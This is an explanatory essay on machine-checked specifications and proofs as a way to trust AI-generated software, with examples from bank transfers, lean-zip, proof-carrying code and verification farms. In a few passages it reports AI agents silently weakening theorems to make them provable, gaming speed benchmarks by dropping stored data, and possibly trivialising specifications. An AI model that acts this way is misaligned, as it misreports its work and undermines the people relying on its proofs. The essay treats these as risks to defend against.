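# Machine-checked specifications as a basis for trusting AI-generated software

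## What a machine-checked specification says and what it means to publish one

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as a precise description requires, with a computer checking the proof. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, but for most of that time it was confined to a few fields where failure does great harm, such as aircraft control and cryptography, because experts needed years to write the proofs. AI systems now produce more code than people can read, and they have also become good at writing proofs. These changes have revived an old proposal that whoever releases a program should also release a formal statement of what it does and a proof of that statement that anyone can check by computer. People who depend on the program could then judge it by the statement without reading the code.

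A bank transfer illustrates the terms. Account A holds 100, account B holds 50, and a program has to move 30 from A to B.

### The transfer, in two versions

A *specification* is a statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. Suppose a program should transfer 30 from account A, which holds 100, to account B, which holds 50. Version 1 of its specification requires that the sum of A and B be the same after the transfer as before, and that neither balance be negative. A program that does nothing satisfies version 1, since the sum is still 150. So does a program that moves the 30 the wrong way and leaves A with 130 and B with 20. Version 1 is a *vacuous specification*, meaning one so weak that useless or harmful programs also satisfy it.

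Version 2 keeps those conditions and adds that if A holds at least 30, A falls by 30 and B rises by 30. The only acceptable result is now 70 in A and 80 in B, so both bad programs fail. A condition like this, on what must be true after the code runs, is called a *postcondition*.

No program can satisfy Version 2 if a customer enters the same account twice. If A and B are both the account that holds 100, Version 2 requires that account to end at both 70 and 130. The usual fix is to add a *precondition*, which is something that must be true before the code runs. Here, the precondition is that A and B are different accounts.

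People do make mistakes in specifications. Certora, a company that sells verification tools for blockchain programs, builds its tutorial *ERC20 Example* around one. The tutorial's rule for a token transfer is that the sender's balance falls by the amount and the recipient's rises by it. The tool checks every possible sender, recipient and amount, and it reports a violation when the sender and recipient are the same. The error is in the rule, not the code. Certora fixes it by adding a separate case instead of a precondition: if the two accounts are the same, the balance must not change.

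The choice between these repairs affects which programs pass. A program might read both balances first and then write the two new ones. Given the same account twice, it writes 70 and then overwrites that with 130, so the customer gains 30. This program satisfies version 2 with the precondition, because the precondition excludes this case, but it fails Certora's corrected rule. With the precondition, whoever calls the program is responsible for avoiding this case, which is fine as long as they know that.

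The scheme goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which uses P {Q} R to mean "if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q finishes". Hoare pointed out that the formula does not guarantee that Q ever finishes. A transfer program that hangs forever satisfies version 2 in Hoare's sense, unless the specification also requires the program to stop.

### Proofs, checkers and what remains to trust

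A *proof* that code meets its specification is a series of steps, each following a fixed rule, that leads from the precondition to the postcondition. Suppose accounts A and B start with balances a and b, and the program checks that A holds at least 30, takes 30 from A, and adds 30 to B. Hoare's rule for instructions that update a balance works backwards. Whatever must be true of the new value after the instruction must already be true, before it runs, of the expression that produces that value.

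- At the end we want A = a − 30 and B = b + 30.
- Before the second instruction, that means A = a − 30 and B + 30 = b + 30, so B = b.
- Before the first, it means A − 30 = a − 30, so A = a, and still B = b.

Those are the starting balances, so the argument is complete. It holds for every b and every a of at least 30. The argument depends on the precondition because its steps treat a change to one account as leaving the other unchanged.

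A *proof checker* is a program that accepts or rejects such a proof, whoever wrote it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best-known systems built around one. Checking a proof is far easier than finding it, so the kernel, the part that does the checking, can be small. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that writing proofs is among the best uses for language models, because if a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

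The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the transfer, it includes the checker, the specification and the compiler, which turns the source code into machine instructions and could in principle turn "take 30" into something else. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a proof about a Lean program requires trusting only the kernel, while a claim about the compiled program requires trusting the compiler too. Producers can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving the theorem about the compiled code directly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) did this in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* for the compiled bytes of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, but their theorem depends on a detailed *system model*, a formal description of the processor, memory and devices.

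### Correct, and correct about what?

Given a proof, a machine can check that code meets its specification, but no proof can settle whether the specification matches what its author or user meant. This second question is called *adequacy*. The do-nothing program, for example, is provably correct against version 1. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a proof shows only that the code agrees with its specification, so a mistake or omission in the specification makes the proof much less valuable.

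*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why adequacy is hard to check automatically. Code can be tested against a specification, but the specification can be tested only against the user's intention, which is in the user's head. Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Mathematicians who use AI have the same problem. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), an AI-written theorem statement can be vacuous or lack a hypothesis and still get a valid proof.

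Machines can help with the second question. Certora's tool, for example, found that the rule and the code disagreed about a transfer from an account to itself. Someone still had to know that paying yourself should leave your balance unchanged, and therefore that the rule was wrong.

### What a producer can publish

A *published specification* is one that the producer releases with the software, so that outsiders can read it or use it in their own tools. Hoare described something similar in 1969. He argued that assertions were the most rigorous way to document a subroutine, and that a programmer could safely replace it with any other subroutine that satisfied the same assertions. A producer can release much more than the specification, and each item is useful to different people.

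| Item | What a user can do with it | What an auditor can do with it | What another tool can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Learn what the program guarantees, and when | Compare it with the contract, law or standard that applies | Check that its own calls meet the preconditions |
| Proof | Run a checker, or rely on someone who has | Re-check it and list the axioms it uses | Accept or reject the program automatically |
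| Code | Little, without expertise | Look for behaviour that the specification leaves open | Test it and scan it for known faults |
| Build instructions | Compile a private copy | Confirm that the distributed file comes from the proved code | Repeat the build and compare the files |
| List of assumptions | See whether they fit the machine at hand | Spend time where the proof gives no help | Flag a setting that breaks them, if the list is formal |

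The proof itself also deserves suspicion. The Lean reference manual separates "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For such cases it recommends that the person checking the proof write the theorem statement independently. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. This would catch a producer who advertises version 2 and proves version 1. Anyone who doubts the kernel can use the independent implementations in different programming languages that Lean (2026) lists, and a disagreement between them would expose a bug.

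seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model for stating assumptions. seL4 is an operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware) that researchers proved correct in 2009. The document lists what the proof takes on trust, including the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. seL4's developers argue that such a list lets an outsider who wants to trust the system examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. A published specification for a real transfer is longer than version 2. In *ERC-20 Properties For Formal Verification*, the auditing firm CertiK sets out ten properties for a token's transfer function. The properties treat self-transfers separately, and one forbids changes to anyone else's balance. CertiK also discloses that its model ignores transaction fees and describes the source code, not the compiled program.

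A proof differs from a test suite mainly in the range of inputs it covers. A test of the transfer runs it on chosen numbers, say 100, 50 and 30, and a developer who never thought of self-transfers will not have tested one. The proof covers every input the precondition allows. However, tests run the actual program on an actual machine, while a proof is about a model of both. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed an informal test as well as a proof, because their theorem restricts what xv6 may print and would hold for a system that prints nothing. They point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds.

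*The Specification Spectrum* observes that programmers who adopt someone else's library rarely audit it and rely on a sparse README file and "a massive stack of unwritten assumptions". No tool can check a program against a README. A specification in checkable form is better, but it can still omit a requirement. The same essay prints an automatic check for a sorting function that tests only whether the output is in order, so a function that returns an empty list passes. Brun and colleagues' specification of sorting includes the missing requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input.

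### Why the idea returned in 2025 and 2026

The first reason is that review has fallen behind. In a 2026 survey of over 1,100 developers by the code-analysis company Sonar, respondents said that 42% of the code they commit comes from AI, and only 48% said they always verify such code before committing it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Sonar sells tools for checking code and a vendor of AI code review sponsored the second survey, so both had an interest in the finding. But records of actual projects suggest the same thing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents proposed to popular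 open-source projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment, so the true share without human review is probably lower.

The second reason is the effort that proofs require. Hoare predicted that proofs would not become widespread "until considerably more powerful proof techniques become available", and his prediction held for half a century. CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005, took about three person-years. The seL4 proof of 2009 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann calculates that this is half a person-day per line of C.

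In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the CertiRocq compiler describes how an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of that compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same developer several months by hand. The agent had that earlier proof to imitate, which must have helped. Also in 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent 102 days verifying xv6, a 6,657-line kernel, with agents writing the proofs. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus server rental. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

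The two kernels are hard to compare directly. The seL4 proof shows that the whole kernel matches an abstract description of its behaviour, while the xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system ever makes progress or that one process cannot leak data to another. On the other hand, xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder, and its proof extends to the machine code. The agents also had help from two experts, who typed about 160,000 words of instructions. Still, the difference is so large that it would probably remain after any reasonable correction.

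AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, but *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says it "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". The CertiRocq developer warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without flagging the change. In the transfer example, that would mean replacing version 2 with version 1.

Sources disagree about how much work it takes to write a specification. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part, and counts this as progress because it is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, thinks a specification is easier to write than an efficient program. De Moura also suggests a shortcut, which is to write a slow program that is obviously right and have the AI prove that its own fast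 version is equivalent. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that the full specification of a messy real-world application is often harder to write, and longer, than the application. They may have different software in mind, since a compression library has a published format to follow and a shop's ordering system does not. The xv6 theorem lies somewhere between these cases. Its statement about what may appear on the screen expands into 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the model of the processor.

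## The case for reading the specification instead of the code

However long a specification takes to write, someone then has to decide whether it is the right one. De Moura, Kleppmann and Lahiri all think that people should spend their time on that question and stop reading the code. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. People increasingly accept AI-written code without reading it.
2. A specification can be far shorter than the code.
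3. Once a checker has accepted the proof, nobody needs to read the code to know that it meets the specification.
4. Human attention is scarce, so it should go to the specification, which no checker can judge.

Lahiri points out that the AI tools of 2021 suggested a few lines at a time, and the developer looked at each suggestion. Agents now write whole features, and the developer has become a supervisor, or just a consumer. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports the same change from two roundtables of researchers and engineers, although this is the participants' impression and not a measurement. De Moura adds, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, that review was unreliable even when people did it. Reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private data of millions of users, for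 two years. This is a good reason to doubt code review, but it doesn't show that the same reviewers would have done better with a specification.

A specification can be short because it covers only what the program must achieve, while the code must also spell out how to achieve it. Programmers already rely on summaries to avoid reading code. mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* lists the usual ones (names, type signatures and comments) and finds none of them trustworthy enough. A comment can be false for years without breaking anything, but if the code stops matching a machine-checked specification, the proof fails. The saving in length varies a lot, though. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel itself.

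Adam Langley makes the point about checkers most directly in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), writing that "once the statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant". De Moura describes an AI that rewrites a library for encrypting web traffic. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker who times the program can learn the key. Tests would not reveal this and a reviewer would probably miss it, but it would be impossible to prove that the running time is independent of the key. The flaw is caught this way only if the specification covers timing.

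Checkers can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind that can let a false theorem through, and recommends that readers run some tests themselves before relying on AI-generated Lean code. Lean's independent checkers protect against this, and de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of them are now verified.

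If all this holds, people only have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant, a task that *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes. Kleppmann expects people to ignore AI-written code as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. Prototypes of such tools already exist. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a team reviews and approves what the software should do, an agent writes the code with a proof, and the reviewer reads a short receipt before accepting the code.

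The compiler comparison is weaker than it looks because a programmer who trusts a compiler has usually written the source code, which determines nearly everything the program will do. A specification usually determines much less, and an AI may have written it too. Accepting both the specification and the code unread is like compiling a stranger's program without reading it.

### lean-zip

The proponents' best example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, set Anthropic's model Claude to work on it with little guidance. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work took about 660 AI sessions and 653 accepted changes between February and April 2026. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation and ran the original library's tests on it. It then stated and proved theorems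 about that implementation, and began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

The central theorem, in ordinary notation, is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem holds for every compression level and for all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB). The size limit is there because Claude's proof needed some bound on the number of steps and this one was big enough, not because of anything in compression itself. *My Lean 4 Experience* prints a later theorem about DEFLATE, the algorithm at the core of zlib. In that theorem, the caller chooses the limit.

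One line can specify thousands of lines of code here because the decompressor has to undo everything the compressor does. The compressor replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, gives common symbols shorter codes, packs the bits together and adds a header. If any step corrupts a single byte of a single possible input, the output no longer matches the input, so the equation is false and no valid proof of it exists. Readers don't need to know anything about compression to see why someone would want the two to match.

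Few programs come with an inverse, however. Langley wrote only a decompressor, for a newer format called Zstandard, and so had no round trip to prove. The theorem in ImperialViolet is about the table that the decompressor uses to turn bits into symbols. One of its four parts is that for every symbol with a non-zero probability, and every target state, exactly one of that symbol's states can reach the target. AI models proved the theorem in about 20 minutes. The theorem is precise and useful, but only someone who has studied the format could tell whether it is right.

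The round-trip line also leaves out a good deal. It would hold even if "compress" and "decompress" both simply copied their input, so it doesn't require any compression. It would also hold if both functions had the same error in their handling of the zlib format, in which case every file would survive the round trip but no other program could open the compressed version. lean-zip has further theorems about its parts, but its agreement with other zlib software rests largely on the original test suite.

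The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it doesn't cover damaged files either. People mostly use a decompressor on files from somewhere else. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result to an audience as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input". This is true of inputs to the compressor, up to the size limit, but a user with a corrupt download might well think it applies to their file too.

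The specification also leaves out speed and memory use. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip for speed, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a Rust library, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. The guarantee stayed the same through all these rewrites, as proponents of reading the specification argue it should. But Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. Similarly, the fastest way for a compressor to satisfy the round-trip theorem is to copy its input, so someone has to keep measuring the size of the output.

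### The search for faults

In April 2026 a programmer removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and then had Claude attack it. The main technique was fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million runs over about 19 hours, plus 48 hand-made files modelled on past attacks on zlib. None of these tests exposed a memory error in the verified code.

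It did expose two faults elsewhere. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and this part uses the size an archive declares without checking it. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To reserve space for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size requested. If a program requests 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and data written to the array can spill into neighbouring memory.

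This is a good record for software that was a few weeks old. The original C library is decades old, and zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* still lists newly fixed memory errors, one of which could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. I doubt the round-trip theorem explains much of the difference. Fuzzers feed a decompressor mostly malformed data, which the theorem does not cover, so someone who had read only the theorem would have had no reason to expect the clean result. That result probably owes more to Lean, which prevents ordinary code from reading or writing outside an array.

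### From tests to whole languages

A round-trip theorem is only one kind of specification. Lahiri orders specifications from partial to complete, and argues that producers should choose among them according to how much reliability they need. One of his examples is the request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. The table is for a user who wants both dropped.

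| Kind of specification | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | Every input that nobody tried |
| Code contract, which the computer checks as the program runs | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs once in the input is in the result | Some speed, and any warning before the fault happens |
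| Logical contract, which a tool proves in advance | The same condition, for all possible lists | Most ordinary programming languages, and most readers |
| Domain-specific language | A description of a network message's layout, from which a tool generates the code that reads it | Everything outside that domain |

A domain-specific language is a small notation for one kind of task. A tool generates the program from a complete description in such a language, so there is no separate program to compare with the description. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents turn the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of message formats. 3DGen has produced verified code for 20 formats. Someone still has to check that the description matches the prose, but the description is about messages and fields instead of loops and memory.

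More complete kinds of specification are not always easier to get right. The contract in the table is Lahiri's own, yet the incorrect result 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies it. Each of those numbers occurs exactly once in the input, and no required number is missing, but the contract doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. The test in the first row would catch a program that made this mistake on that list, which is a good argument for publishing both. Lahiri also recommends combining the levels.

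### Readers who know no logic

Most users could not read a formal specification. De Moura answers that AI can explain specifications in plain language, and Kleppmann agrees, calling the risk of losing subtleties in translation "manageable". Neither offers evidence for this, and a reader who relies on a model's explanation still has to trust a model. Some researchers have a tool translate the specification back into English and compare it with the original request. De Moura also suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification, but that only helps people who read code.

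Lahiri prefers to ask users about examples. His group's tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and prompts the user to choose the right answer. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might prompt the user to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has ruled out repeats without seeing any logic. In a small trial, developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with this help. The method can settle only questions on which the candidates differ, so it misses any mistake they all share.

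Jason Hickey's Salt method, which he describes in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, tries to make the simplified version itself trustworthy. A person asks for something in English and an AI agent returns five things:

- the program, P
- its specification, S
- a proof that P meets S
- tests, including some designed to fail if the proof has no force
- certificates, which restate the specification in simpler vocabulary

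Here a certificate is a simpler statement, S′, together with a checked proof that the specification S implies S′. Since the program P meets S, it also meets S′. S′ may omit some of what was proved, but it cannot add anything false, whereas an AI's free-form explanation can.

In the bank transfer example, a certificate for version 2 could be "if A holds 100 and B holds 50, they end at 70 and 80", which anyone can read. Suppose the agent had proved only version 1, the vacuous one about the total, without saying so. Version 1 does not imply that A ends at 70, so a request for this certificate would fail and expose the weak specification. A reader who asked only for "no money disappears" would get a true certificate and not discover the problem. Hickey therefore describes review as interrogation, in which the person keeps asking for new consequences and variants. This catches the omissions that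 the reader thinks to ask about.

Salt also fixes the requirements before any code exists. The person writes the objective in prose, and the system searches it for inconsistencies and gaps, then conducts a recorded interview to resolve them. The resulting requirements, which include success criteria, are the source for both the specification and the code. Hickey argues that a specification written after the code only describes what the code does. Another rule forbids agents from weakening a statement to complete a proof, a habit the CertiRocq developer warned about.

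Hickey used the method for five weeks to direct AI agents on a large body of mathematics and a small computer system, from application code down to a processor design, without reviewing any proofs. The achievement is real, but it comes from one expert who has worked on formal methods since the 1990s. The verification also has gaps. In the chip design of 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) came from artifacts that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but Lean's kernel more or less guarantees that. He does not report how often reading a certificate exposed a wrong specification, which would be more useful to know.

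### Trying it on a bank

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, applied this argument to an online-banking service and did not read the generated code. Farchi described users, accounts, ownership and transfers in English with light mathematics. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, such as whether a balance could go negative, wrote a proof that no transfer changes the total amount of money, and generated a Python simulation. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the statement about the total and its proof stayed the same.

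The statement did not have to change when the new features arrived because it does not mention them. Farchi takes the lack of change as a sign that the method still works as software grows, but I think it mostly shows how little the statement requires. A program that accepted scheduled transfers and never carried them out would also keep the total constant.

Farchi acknowledges the study's other limits. One person wrote the specification and judged the results, with no control group or independent replication. There is also no proof that the Python code meets the specification. The program checked the total as it ran, and the total was correct in every run, but those checks cover only the transfers that happened. The study therefore lacks the third step of the argument, which is supposed to make it safe to leave the code unread.

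A careful reader can catch an omission that a proof doesn't reveal. ChatGPT also wrote a version of the specification in Z, an established formal notation. This version identified the user making each transfer but didn't require that user to own the account the money came from, so a program that let customers transfer money from each other's accounts would have satisfied it. Farchi noticed and added the condition. The proof hadn't exposed the omission because the total stays the same whoever owns the money.

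The published version still contains a second omission. The specification does not require the source and target of a transfer to be different accounts, the same mistake as in Certora's tutorial. The proof treats the two accounts as separate terms in a sum, so it does not hold when they are the same. Farchi had read the proof and judged it correct.

A proof checker would have caught the second omission, because the proof fails without the missing condition, but not the first, because the theorem is true with or without the ownership rule. Only a reader who knew how bank accounts work could have noticed that the rule was missing. The case for reading specifications instead of code depends on readers reliably noticing such omissions, including in specifications they did not write. Experimenters have only begun to measure how often readers do.

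## The case for specifications that other programs check

A person who reads a specification may not notice that a condition is missing, and a checker won't detect the omission either. But once someone has written the condition down, a checker can apply it to every program it is given. Some researchers therefore want specifications to be written mainly for other programs to read.

### Proof-carrying code

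Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked this out for operating systems. An application sometimes needs to run its own code inside the kernel, where it is fast but where one bad write to memory could crash the machine. Their main example was the packet filter, a small routine that looks at each arriving network packet and decides whether the application wants it. Existing systems checked the filter's actions as it ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee had the application prove in advance that its filter was safe:

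1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement that the program is safe, the rules that a proof may use, and a precondition describing how the kernel will call the code.
2. The producer compiles a program, applies the procedure to it and proves the resulting statement.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof together.
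4. The kernel applies the procedure to the code it received and checks that the proof proves that statement.
5. If so, the kernel runs the code any number of times without further checks.

Because of step 4, tampering can't get unsafe code accepted. If someone alters the code in transit, the kernel will usually derive a different statement, which the old proof doesn't fit. If someone alters both the code and the proof so that they still match, the new code is safe too. A digital signature only shows who supplied the code, and Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make mistakes. The receiver has to trust only its own policy and the checker, which was about five pages of C.

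Necula and Lee's smallest example is about permissions. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a value. A program may read both, but may change the value only if the tag is not zero. The precondition therefore grants three things:

- The tag is readable.
- The value is readable.
- If the tag is not zero, the value is writable.

The example program adds 1 to the value if the tag allows it. The procedure works backwards through the program's seven instructions, much as Hoare's rule did for the transfer, and adds a condition at each memory access. The resulting conditions are that the value is readable, the tag is readable and, if the tag is not zero, the value is writable. The precondition guarantees all of this, so the proof is short, and the checker accepted it in 1.4 milliseconds. If the producer had left out the test of the tag, the value would have to be writable whatever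 the tag was. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof would exist.

The policy for packet filters has four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards, and must not modify certain processor registers. Because a filter cannot jump backwards, it always finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions, and checking each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones and about 25% faster than ones with added safety checks. For one filter, the time saved over the fastest alternative made up for the time spent on the proof after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute of traffic on their network.

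The same four rules apply to every submitted filter, so people need to read them carefully only once, whereas specifications written for individual programs require a new reading each time. However, such a general policy cannot specify what a particular filter is meant to do. A filter that rejects every packet is safe under the rules, just as a program that does nothing satisfied version 1 of the transfer specification.

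Necula and Lee considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. They called their theorem prover a toy, and a programmer sometimes had to add facts about arithmetic to it. AI has since removed much of this obstacle, as the agent-written proofs about CertiRocq and xv6 show.

### Proofs for AI code completions

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, adapted the idea to AI tools that complete a programmer's code. In one of their examples, a function was supposed to read a user's public key, but GitHub Copilot completed it in 2023 with code that read the private key. In their scheme, PC3 ("proof-carrying code completions"), the AI provider has to supply a proof with each completion, and the user's own computer checks it. Users pick a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains the pattern ..", rather than writing any logic,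 and keep it for all later completions. A team or project can also choose the property for everyone.

PC3 sends every dangerous operation, such as opening or writing a file, through a fixed set of functions that have the chosen property as preconditions. The model writes its code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny rejects any call that might break a precondition, and the model gets the error messages and up to five attempts.

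Kamran and colleagues tried this on one task, which was to write a function that adds a file name to the folder /home/user/documents/. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted any name. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the name "../../etc/passwd" leads out of the documents folder to files the function should never reach. With PC3, GPT-4 produced a version that Dafny verified on the first attempt, for about 11 cents. The researchers also made sure that its preconditions didn't contradict each other, because any code will pass if no input can satisfy the preconditions.

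One task, with preconditions that the researchers translated by hand, shows only that the idea can work. The guarantee also holds only if the file name contains no dots, which GPT-4's function sets as a precondition and never tests, so the caller has to ensure it. If the caller is also verified code, the duty passes to its own caller, and so on up to the code that receives the name from outside and has to test it. If the caller is ordinary Python, nothing enforces the precondition.

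### Building on a postcondition

Dividing duties this way makes it possible to verify large programs. A tool verifies each function separately. Where one function calls another, the tool checks that the caller has met the precondition and then assumes the postcondition, without examining the called function's code.

Suppose version 2 of the transfer works for any amount, and a program uses it to pay two bills from account A, which holds 100. The program sends 30 to B, which holds 50, and then 60 to C, which is empty. The program's own specification requires A to end with 10, B with 80 and C with 60.

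- Before the first transfer, the tool checks that A and B are different accounts. It then assumes that A holds 70 and B holds 80.
- Before the second, it checks that A and C are different. A holds 70, which is enough, so A ends at 10 and C rises by 60.

The proof still fails. Version 2 covers only the two accounts in a transfer, so it allows the first transfer to change C's balance and the second to change B's. Someone has to add the condition from CertiK's list that no transfer changes anyone else's balance. The failed proof exposed an omission that a person could easily have missed, but only because the bill-paying program's specification depended on the missing guarantee. If that specification had required only that the program finish without an error, the check would not have revealed the omission.

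A postcondition that guarantees more than the code delivers does more harm. Suppose the transfer function is a thin layer over a bank's old, unverified computer system, which silently rejects transfers above a daily limit. The layer's postcondition doesn't mention the limit. A payroll program sends 30 from A to B, and the tool concludes that B now holds 80. A second program relies on this to pay a bill of 60 from B, but the bank rejected the first transfer, so B still holds only 50. The proofs are all valid, but they and every program built on the transfer function rely on the same false postcondition.

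A checker would have rejected this postcondition if someone had tried to prove it against the old system's code. False postconditions therefore get in mainly where verified code interacts with unverified code, as it does in nearly all real software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes such a boundary in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The verifier checked calls to the network functions and the random-number source against those functions' contracts but did not examine the functions themselves.

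In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that teams across a company write and review only the specifications, or contracts, of their modules. A shared group of AI agents would check the teams' specifications for contradictions and then write the code. For example, a payments team might require every transfer to take effect at once while a fraud team requires large transfers to wait for approval. A machine can prove that no program satisfies both requirements.

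Most of this is still a design, and its certificate checker does not exist yet. Hickey reports that, on five components written in Rust, an agent that also had to specify and verify its code always cost more than one that did not, and at most 2.9 times as much. Those figures come from one model and three runs per condition.

### A refutation to check by hand

Dafny and many similar tools rely on a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, instead of writing out a proof for a small kernel to check. For the transfer, the solver searches for starting balances that meet the precondition but lead to a result that violates the postcondition. If it finds some, anyone can confirm them with a little arithmetic. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the tool counts the program as verified, but there is no proof to inspect. Solvers are large programs with a record of bugs,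 and a wrong "unsatisfiable" can make the tool accept a program that violates its specification.

The remedy is for the solver to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program can check. (This is the usual meaning of the word. The certificates in Hickey's Salt method are simplified specifications.) Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses, in which x and y can each be true or false:

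1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A solver claims that no choice of x and y satisfies all four. Its certificate adds two steps:

5. x, from clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail. So x is true.
6. Contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 then fails.

A reader could try all four combinations of two variables, but 300 variables have 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each step of the certificate names, in order, the earlier clauses it uses, so the checker can follow them without searching. This means the checker can be small enough for a person to verify.

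### The zero-trust farm

Philipp, of the German security company secunet, used certificates to build what *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* calls a verification farm. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or the proofs. Philipp designed the farm on the assumption that any agent may make mistakes or cheat, for instance by weakening a specification until it is trivial, and that any solver may give a wrong answer. The farm accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts the answer's certificate.

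Almost every certificate format has two checkers. Agents first write a specification in Isabelle, with a proof that the checker accepts a certificate only if the solver's claim is true. Isabelle generates a slow reference checker from the specification. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a verification tool for Rust, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. The two checkers have separate data structures and separate proofs, so a mistake in one is likely to show up as a disagreement between them. However, agents based on the same model may make the same mistake in both.

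The farm freezes the specification after a person and other agents review it. Agents that implement it may not change it, but they can report, with evidence, that it is unworkable. The finished program comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything users still have to take on trust, with a reason for each item. The manifest resembles seL4's list of assumptions, but a tool also compares part of it with the code and raises an error if, for example, a proof contains a shortcut that the manifest omits.

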